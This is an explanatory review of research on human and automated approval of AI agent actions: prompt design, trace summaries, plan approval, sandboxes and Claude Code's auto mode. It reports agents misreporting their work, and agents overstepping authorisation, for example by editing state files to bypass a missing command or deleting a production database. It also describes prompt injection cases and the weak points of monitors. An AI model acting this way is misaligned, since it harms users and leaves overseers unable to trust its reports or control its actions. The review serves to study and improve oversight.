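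The persistent and interrupting warnings also led many people who noticed nothing wrong to trust the agent more. They took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after security, and one IT professional said that the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". That conclusion is sensible for a well-designed product but dangerous when the agent is compromised. An approval prompt could have the same effect by leading people to believe that the software catches anything serious.

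Every task in the experiment contained an attack, so Li and colleagues couldn't measure how people respond to false alarms. In daily use, most interruptions would happen when there was no attack, and people would gradually get used to the dialog.

### Reading back through the agent's steps

To check an action's consequences, an approver may need to look at what the agent did earlier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people read a record of an agent's steps, called a *trace*. Their agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

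In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could read the ordinary trace. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart on screen held two.

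In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answer to a finished task was right. They saw the full trace beside one of three summaries. The flowchart showed the sequence of steps. The text summary linked its statements to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time |
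|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect which tasks were harder. The participants' reasons are still informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart easily gives that impression, because a sensible plan produces a sensible flowchart even if the agent misread a page along the way.

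In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that combined the requirements, the assumptions and a short summary with the full trace, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Two answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
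| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time on wrong answers they caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. With the combined display, participants caught errors faster but no more often, and those who missed an error felt more confident. The size of that difference in confidence is uncertain because it rests on 11 judgements with each display.

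The ticks may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. One participant said that with the check mark, the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". In the four-screen experiment, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy better with the linked consequence. The consequence statements were correct, and Hossain and colleagues designed them to come from a record of what the tools did, not from the agent's account.

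### Making the approver act on the key field

People can overlook a field even when it is correct. One remedy is to disable the risky button until the person has interacted with the field that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game's website showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install software, which listed the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft".

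| Dialog | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 61% | 35% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second delay | 69% | 40% |
| Person moves the mouse across the name | 64% | 44% |
| Person retypes the name | 68% | 40% |

With the ordinary dialog, people were hardly more likely to refuse the fake publisher than the real one, but the other designs led them to distinguish between the two. Some people may not have wanted even genuine software, so the right-hand column isn't purely a false refusal rate, but the increase over the ordinary dialog is a drawback of the design.

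Even when a prompt directs people's attention to the right field, they may still approve a request for a bad reason. Retyping a name ensures that the person has looked at it, yet 31 of 96 people retyped the fake name and installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 could pick the fake name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had recognised the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

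A second experiment, in which a game asked for access to the computer's storage, shows that such designs can also make people refuse harmless requests. Making people retype the requested permission raised refusals of a dangerous request from 49% to 93%, but it also raised refusals of a harmless one from 43% to 77%. With a ten-second delay and a moving highlight, 81% refused the dangerous request and 76% refused the harmless one. Most people seem to have given up on the game regardless of what it requested. Each group had only about 30 people, but the increase in refusals of the harmless request is large.

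### What survives repetition

*Your Attention Please* also contains the experiment in which, after two and a half minutes of repetition, only 14% of people noticed at once that an ordinary dialog had changed. With yellow text on black, which had worked well on newcomers, 15% noticed. The figure rose to 58% when people moved the mouse across the field, and to about 74% when they retyped it.

In the follow-up, as Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues report in *Harder to Ignore?*, more repetition did not reduce the share of people who noticed the change when they had to swipe across the field or retype it. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the test with the original software and got a less encouraging result for swiping:

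| | Noticed after 1 repetition | Noticed after 20 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 28% | 15% |
| Swipe across the field | 55% | 37% |

After 20 repetitions, swiping still more than doubled the share of people who noticed, but it did not prevent the decline. The median response at that point took 4.7 seconds with swiping, compared with 2.0 seconds for the ordinary dialog. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about four and a half more minutes on them, which is acceptable. It is unknown whether the benefit would last for thousands of prompts.

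In a larger experiment with 1,236 people, Busse and colleagues let some participants build up a small bonus that they would lose by accepting a message from an unknown sender. The prospect of losing money reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Experiments with nothing at stake may therefore underestimate how well people use a good prompt.

A prompt can also change its appearance each time, which adds no steps. In the three-week app experiment, changing the appearance slowed the decline in students' refusals of risky apps. The students used their own phones, so this is one of the few remedies with evidence from phones, but that evidence doesn't include a false refusal rate.

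All these designs require the designer to know which field deserves attention. Swiping across the recipient's name could help people notice a wrong address, but not that `report.csv` contains raw rows. Making people swipe across the wrong field could even convince them that they had checked the request.

### Highlights, order and checklists

Code reviewers often get reading aids such as marked edits, a chosen order of files or a checklist. The experiments on warnings and traces include versions of all three, but mostly combined with other changes.

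Highlighting can save approvers from having to search for a detail. In the third trace study, one participant who had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot found the marks in the combined display especially helpful. The researchers had placed those marks by hand. Software can find the changed lines in a file without any judgement, so a diff is a fairly safe form of highlighting. Marking the suspicious part of a command is riskier, because an approver who trusts the mark may skip the rest. Highlighting can also lose its effect. In the warning experiments, which used yellow text, colour alone stopped working once people were used to it.

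There is less evidence on how to order the information. Hossain and colleagues' rearranged screen saved about five seconds compared with a list in time order, but it also added a sentence that drew the facts together, so the order may not explain all of the saving. Time order can also help. One participant in the second trace study looked for the first error, since nothing after it would be reliable, and found this hard when a summary reversed the steps. An approver deciding on one action probably wants to see the restriction and the consequence first, followed by the steps in time order.

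Checklists differ in who does the checking. Fagan's inspectors worked through every branch of a program themselves, whereas participants in the trace studies got a list that somebody had already ticked. Some relied on it heavily, and one predicted that in daily use there would be too many requirements to check them all. People also tended to check things that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, while missing an error elsewhere. An unticked question, such as "Does this file contain only totals?", might lead approvers to do the checking themselves, but none of these experiments included one.

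Participants particularly valued the list of assumptions. In the aquarium task, the agent had to guess whether the family lived in the state, which affected the price. The user could immediately correct a wrong guess, but only if the display showed it.

### Explanations written by a model

Most previews already contain an explanation written by a model, the agent's own description. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much agents leave out when they describe their work. They compared coding agents' final messages with the software's log of what the agents did, using 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The final messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A second model that read only the final message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

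Summaries are partly meant to leave out detail, such as every file the agent opened. The method also matches each statement to at most one action, so "I updated the tests" counts as covering only one edit, even if the agent made ten. More worryingly, reports covered no more of the work in sessions that went well than in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent, so a report that seems full is no sign of good work. And the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it did. An approver who relies on such a report would be least likely to learn about large departures.

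These reports described finished work, while a preview describes one pending action, which is much easier to cover completely. But a description that fully covered sending the invoice email would still omit where the attachment came from.

A separate model could write the explanation from the log instead. Sun and colleagues built software that groups the evidence in a long session by what the agent was doing and links each item to its source. They asked eight models to find decisions that the user should check. In most settings, the models found more of those decisions and located the evidence better with the software than with the original material. One test used real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. Even with the grouped evidence, the best models scored only about 0.5 out of 1 at identifying the decision the user objected to. An approver who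 saw only what such a model selected would therefore miss many decisions. All the readers in these tests were models, so the scores don't show whether human approvers would decide better.

### A phone preview, field by field

Suppose the user receives the request to send `report.csv` as a chat message on their phone. The message contains the email tool's name, the description "Send invoice summary to auditor" and two buttons. Even an attentive approver has no reason to refuse. The table shows the message rewritten with the methods above, using an invented auditor's name and number of rows.

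| Field | Before | After | Evidence for the change | Tested on phones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Missing | You asked: "summary totals only" | Catch rate rose from 56.7% to 67.5% with the instruction and a log | No |
| Action and recipient | "Send invoice summary to auditor" | Email `report.csv` to Lena Ortiz, external auditor | Catch rate rose from 45.0% to 56.7% with exact arguments | Only for bank transfers |
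| Attachment | Missing | 212 rows. Tap to open | Interruptions helped most where checking was easy | No |
| Consequence | Missing | This would send raw invoice rows to the auditor | Catch rate rose from 67.5% to 75.8%, possibly by chance | No |
| Agent's description | First line | Last line, labelled as the agent's | Agents' reports leave out most actions and drift towards the plan | No |
| Allow button | One tap | Works after a swipe across the consequence | 37% noticed a change after 20 repetitions, compared with 15% | No, only with a mouse |
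| Appearance | Always the same | Layout varies | 76% of risky apps refused after three weeks, compared with 55% | Yes, for app permissions |

The improvements can't be added together to predict a catch rate, because they come from different experiments and some overlap. The 75.8% is the closest measured figure for the wording, but those participants had a full screen and no other tasks, and half the requests they saw were harmful.

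The preview shows the instruction first because it is short and gives the approver something to compare with the rest. The approver can tap to see the full log. If the gain in the four-screen experiment came from the log rather than the instruction, this preview will lose some of that gain. The rewritten text has about 35 words and takes roughly nine seconds to read at four words a second, so an approver who allows the request after three seconds has not read all of it.

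The consequence line must come from the software's record of what the tools did. If that record has a gap, the line should still appear and read "Unknown: no record of how the agent made this file". Refusing should always take a single tap. The swipe is worth the extra seconds only for requests that send data out, spend money or delete something. On a phone, the movement may become automatic sooner than it did with a mouse, because people already swipe to unlock the screen and clear notifications.

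Much less of this works for a shell command. For `python3 setup.py`, the preview could show the script's length and whether the agent had written or changed it, and let the approver open it. The consequence line would have to remain "unknown" unless other software had analysed the script first.

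## Does it help to ask less often, or to ask about whole plans?

An approver may get dozens of prompts a day, so even a well-designed preview may not get their full attention. Agent makers have therefore also changed when their software asks for approval and what it asks about. Some agents present a whole plan before they start. Others ask only before leaving a restricted environment, or only before taking an irreversible action. Increasingly, a second model answers most requests for the person.

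### Approving a plan

A coding agent can write a plan and ask the user to accept or reject all of it before changing anything. The user then makes one larger decision instead of many small ones, while the task they just described is still on their mind. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more.

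Users may well read plans more closely than single prompts, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. If a plan contained 16 separate decisions and users objected to each at the usual 3% rate, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of plans without reading any more closely. Users probably also reject many plans because they want a different approach, not because they see something harmful. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant the same overreach in a plan and in a single prompt, then compare how often users catch it. Plans may help mainly by giving the agent clearer instructions. That would fit the live-web study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in which plans prevented problems more than they helped people correct them.

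A plan can't show facts that the agent has yet to discover. Suppose a user approves the plan "Delete the branches we have already merged". The agent looks up the branches after approval, and one wrong name in the list it passes to the delete command could cause harm. A prompt injection can also arrive after approval, in a page the agent reads while carrying out the plan.

An agent can describe a step precisely and still carry it out wrongly. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent's list showed that it had clicked 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Someone who had approved a plan with the right date would have had no reason to object.

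Developers nevertheless tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. One remedy is to ask the user again when the agent departs from the plan. Sun and colleagues added a review step to Codex that checks, among other things, whether a change of approach needs the user's approval. On five research tasks adapted from known problems, Codex disclosed the key issues only when it had the review step. These five selected cases show that the method can work, but not how often it would miss a change.

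### Checks along the way

Zhou and colleagues also tested pausing for checks partway through a task. Their software chooses when to pause by weighing the time a check takes against the time people would lose by finding an error late. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 87.5% of steps right will complete eight without an error only 34% of the time, so it is often quicker to check before the end.

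The researchers had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Nearly all the benefit came in tasks where the error occurred early. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Each check took 38% less time because people only had to consider the latest steps, and 39 of the 48 preferred intermediate checks.

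These results are about time, not catch rates, and people checked steps that had already run. The method schedules checks by how likely an error is, without considering how much harm it would do, so an agent that almost never fails would get almost no checks, even before deleting a database. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that future versions require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

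Batch review works similarly. The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together, so the approver can judge related edits side by side. But one answer covers everything, which makes it easy to approve a bad edit among fifty good ones. Batch review also comes too late to stop anything that has already left the computer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested a file system that keeps an agent's changes reversible. Harm occurred in 21.2% of 682 tasks, about as often as with no approval at all (19.7%), partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it. The agent decided what to undo in this test, so a human reviewer might have restored more of the files.

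### Letting the agent work inside a boundary

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking for approval. In the snapshot of Codex use from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions would have asked a person for approval.

Fewer prompts should slow habituation, and a larger share of those that remain are worth reading. The seven actions the automated reviewer denied were about 1 in 1,400 of all actions but 1 in 100 of those that crossed the boundary. However, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone won't make people careful.

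The new weakness is that harm inside the boundary never triggers a prompt, such as when an agent deletes the wrong folder within the project. Wu and colleagues left Codex's automated reviewer out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would have happened inside Codex's default sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

Sandbox boundaries also tend to widen, because new tools may need access that the sandbox blocks and users get tired of granting it case by case. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way of narrowing permissions again. In July 2025, the coding company Replit's agent deleted a production database, which they trace to a sandbox that gave a development task write access to live data.

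### Asking only before irreversible actions

Software can also ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo, such as making a payment, sending a message or deleting data that has no backup. The approver can correct other mistakes afterwards. For this to work, the software has to recognise which actions are irreversible.

Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories such as spending money or deleting something. When a simulated user banned a category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in it and stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Yan also had the model sort ten deliberately difficult tools ten times each, and it categorized five of them inconsistently.

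Better tool descriptions would not solve this completely, because a command's consequences can depend on the folder it runs in. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which usually removes old build files and recompiles the program. A file in the project determines what "clean" removes. In one of their two example projects, the command deletes only the build files, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. Clicks on a screen present the same problem. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

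The agent may also have made the important choices before it asks. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's browser agent asked before placing an order, but it frustrated participants by choosing between several valid options without consulting them. A prompt that says "Place order?" doesn't show the options the agent passed over. Approvers can miss violations that build up over several steps for the same reason. Copying raw invoice rows into `report.csv` is reversible, so an agent that asks only before irreversible steps wouldn't ask until it was about to send the file.

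### How an automated check decides

An automated check can review every action without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, handles an action in this order:

1. The software immediately allows tools that can only read, and actions covered by a narrow standing rule. It ignores rules as broad as "any Python program".
2. It also allows file edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
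3. A model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons about the action at greater length and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. Repeated blocks bring in the user.

A separate filter scans the web pages, files and other material the agent reads, and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection.

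The two rounds of judgement involve a trade-off. The quick round alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would make the agent tedious to use. The longer round reduces this to 0.4%, but raises the share of real overreach that gets through from 6.6% to 17%. The makers' own tests give these results for the complete checks:

| Test | Harmful actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
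| Anthropic, real overreach and ordinary use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial overreach and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

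Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to find the check's weak points. Anthropic then improved the check, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Prompt injection results look better still. Automatic review reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. The testing company Trajectory Labs also tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three recent Claude models, and none succeeded in auto mode. That test shows little about what the check added, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with the safeguards off.

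### Results from real sessions

Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity, but the way Anthropic selected the sessions could distort the difference.

The share of flagged sessions that ended in serious harm could be lower in auto mode even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 60 in each group ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

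The amount of work in a session could distort the comparison in the other direction. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic. If auto mode sessions also contain more actions, they offer more chances for something to go wrong, and comparing the shares of harmful sessions would understate how much safer auto mode is per action. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harmful actions per thousand actions in all sessions. The existing comparison gives no sign that auto mode is more dangerous than routine approval, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 isn't a reliable measure of how much safer it is.

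### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

An independent test produced far worse results on ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but not the exact target, extent or risk. The tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. An agent in auto mode took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with what the user had authorised.

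Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts, and the rest of this table follows from the percentages that Ji and colleagues report:

| What happened to the action | Beyond what the user authorised | Within it |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| The check allowed it | 64 | 47 |
| It never reached the check | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

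Auto mode therefore let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. In 51 of those cases, the agent had edited a file inside the project, which the software allows without a check. For example, when the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the state of the system.

Even among the actions it reviewed, the check blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions did not separate the two. Its decisions seem to have depended on how dangerous an action looked. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions in requests about a single object and 78% in requests with the widest reach, and it blocked authorised actions more often in high-risk settings.

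Ji and colleagues stress that these requests are much harder than those in ordinary use, so their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since given the check more information, such as whether a folder contains unsaved work. No people took the same test. The user who wrote the request would know which job they meant, but would still have to read the job's name in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues examined a different gap, harm hidden in the programs that a command runs. They used auto mode with another company's model as the judge, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. Of 102 tasks in which an ordinary command would run a destructive program, 63% ended in harm.

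Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a copy of the working environment with no network connection. It reports which files changed and what the program tried to send, and a model uses this report to decide whether to keep the result. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks where the program was harmless. Without the report, the same model blocked 62% of them because it could not tell the harmless programs from the destructive ones.

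A human approver might benefit just as much from a one-line notice that a command "would delete the source code", though Wu and colleagues did not test this. A trial run can still miss harm, because a malicious program could detect that it is running in a copy and delay any harmful actions. It also can't show what a remote service would have done with a real request.

### A second approver

A company could also require two people to approve an action, so that either can refuse it. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, and they decide independently, together they would catch 25% (1 − 0.864 × 0.864). False refusals would also nearly double, from 3% to 6%.

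In practice, two approvers are likely to miss many of the same requests. Suppose a fifth of dangerous commands look alarming, 68% of people refuse those, and nobody refuses the rest. One approver would still catch 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but two would catch only 18%. The two approvers may also both be at the end of a long day, and they see the same preview. The people who had to sign Bybit's transfers all relied on the same false web page.

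Anthropic's experiment shows such overlap between two approvers, the testers and the automated check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's.

Knowing about the other approver can also make each one less careful, because each may assume the other will read the command. If this cut each person's catch rate from 13.6% to 7%, the pair would catch no more than one person alone. Pairs of code reviewers at Lucent found more defects than single reviewers, which gives some reason for optimism, but their task was to read code and each prepared separately. The size of the effect on agent approvals is unknown.

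A second model has similar limits. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed correct and incorrect versions of code changes that agents had written. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect versions, while the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models had the wrong information, and adding another reader with the same information would not have fixed that. A second approver should help more if they know something the first doesn't. For example, the user could confirm the intention and the database's owner could confirm what the command would delete.

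### Whether to keep routine approval

Those who would replace routine approval argue that it provides little protection and drives people to worse habits. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions, which leaves them worse off than an imperfect check would. When an automated check blocks something legitimate, it also interrupts people less, because the agent often finds another way without involving anyone. At OpenAI, this happened after more than half of the denials.

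Wang and colleagues make the opposing case. They argue that only the user knows what they meant, and that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out information that no model can recover, however capable. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a model that guards it. Their argument from industry practice no longer holds, since auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For inattentive approvers, they propose better and fewer prompts, as browser makers did with security warnings.

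*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who rarely have to judge an agent's work may, over time, lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation that they need when a difficult case reaches them. The paper therefore recommends regular practice without AI, breaks, and reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. This possible loss of skill is an objection to routine prompts as well as automated checks, because clicking through prompts doesn't keep people in practice.

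The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a particular tool to download some files before running the tests. The tool secretly steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this and would rather limit what the agent can access. Routine approval wouldn't do much better, because the command would look like an ordinary part of setting up the tests.

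The two sides disagree less about consequential actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and wrote in March that auto mode could not simply replace careful review of them. When OpenAI's automated reviewer is turned on, it handles most Codex approval requests, but Codex still asks the user before it operates an app on their computer.

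Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed reserve human review for similar actions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A vendor chose these success stories, so they illustrate a sensible division of work but are not evidence that it prevents harm.

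The case for keeping a person on such actions depends on whether someone who has chosen to check a production change reads it far more carefully than the paid testers read their prompts, and nobody has tested this. If they do, they can catch actions that look reasonable but aren't what the user meant, which the automated check handles worst. Otherwise, a human approval after the automated check adds almost nothing, as the six extra catches in Anthropic's experiment suggest.
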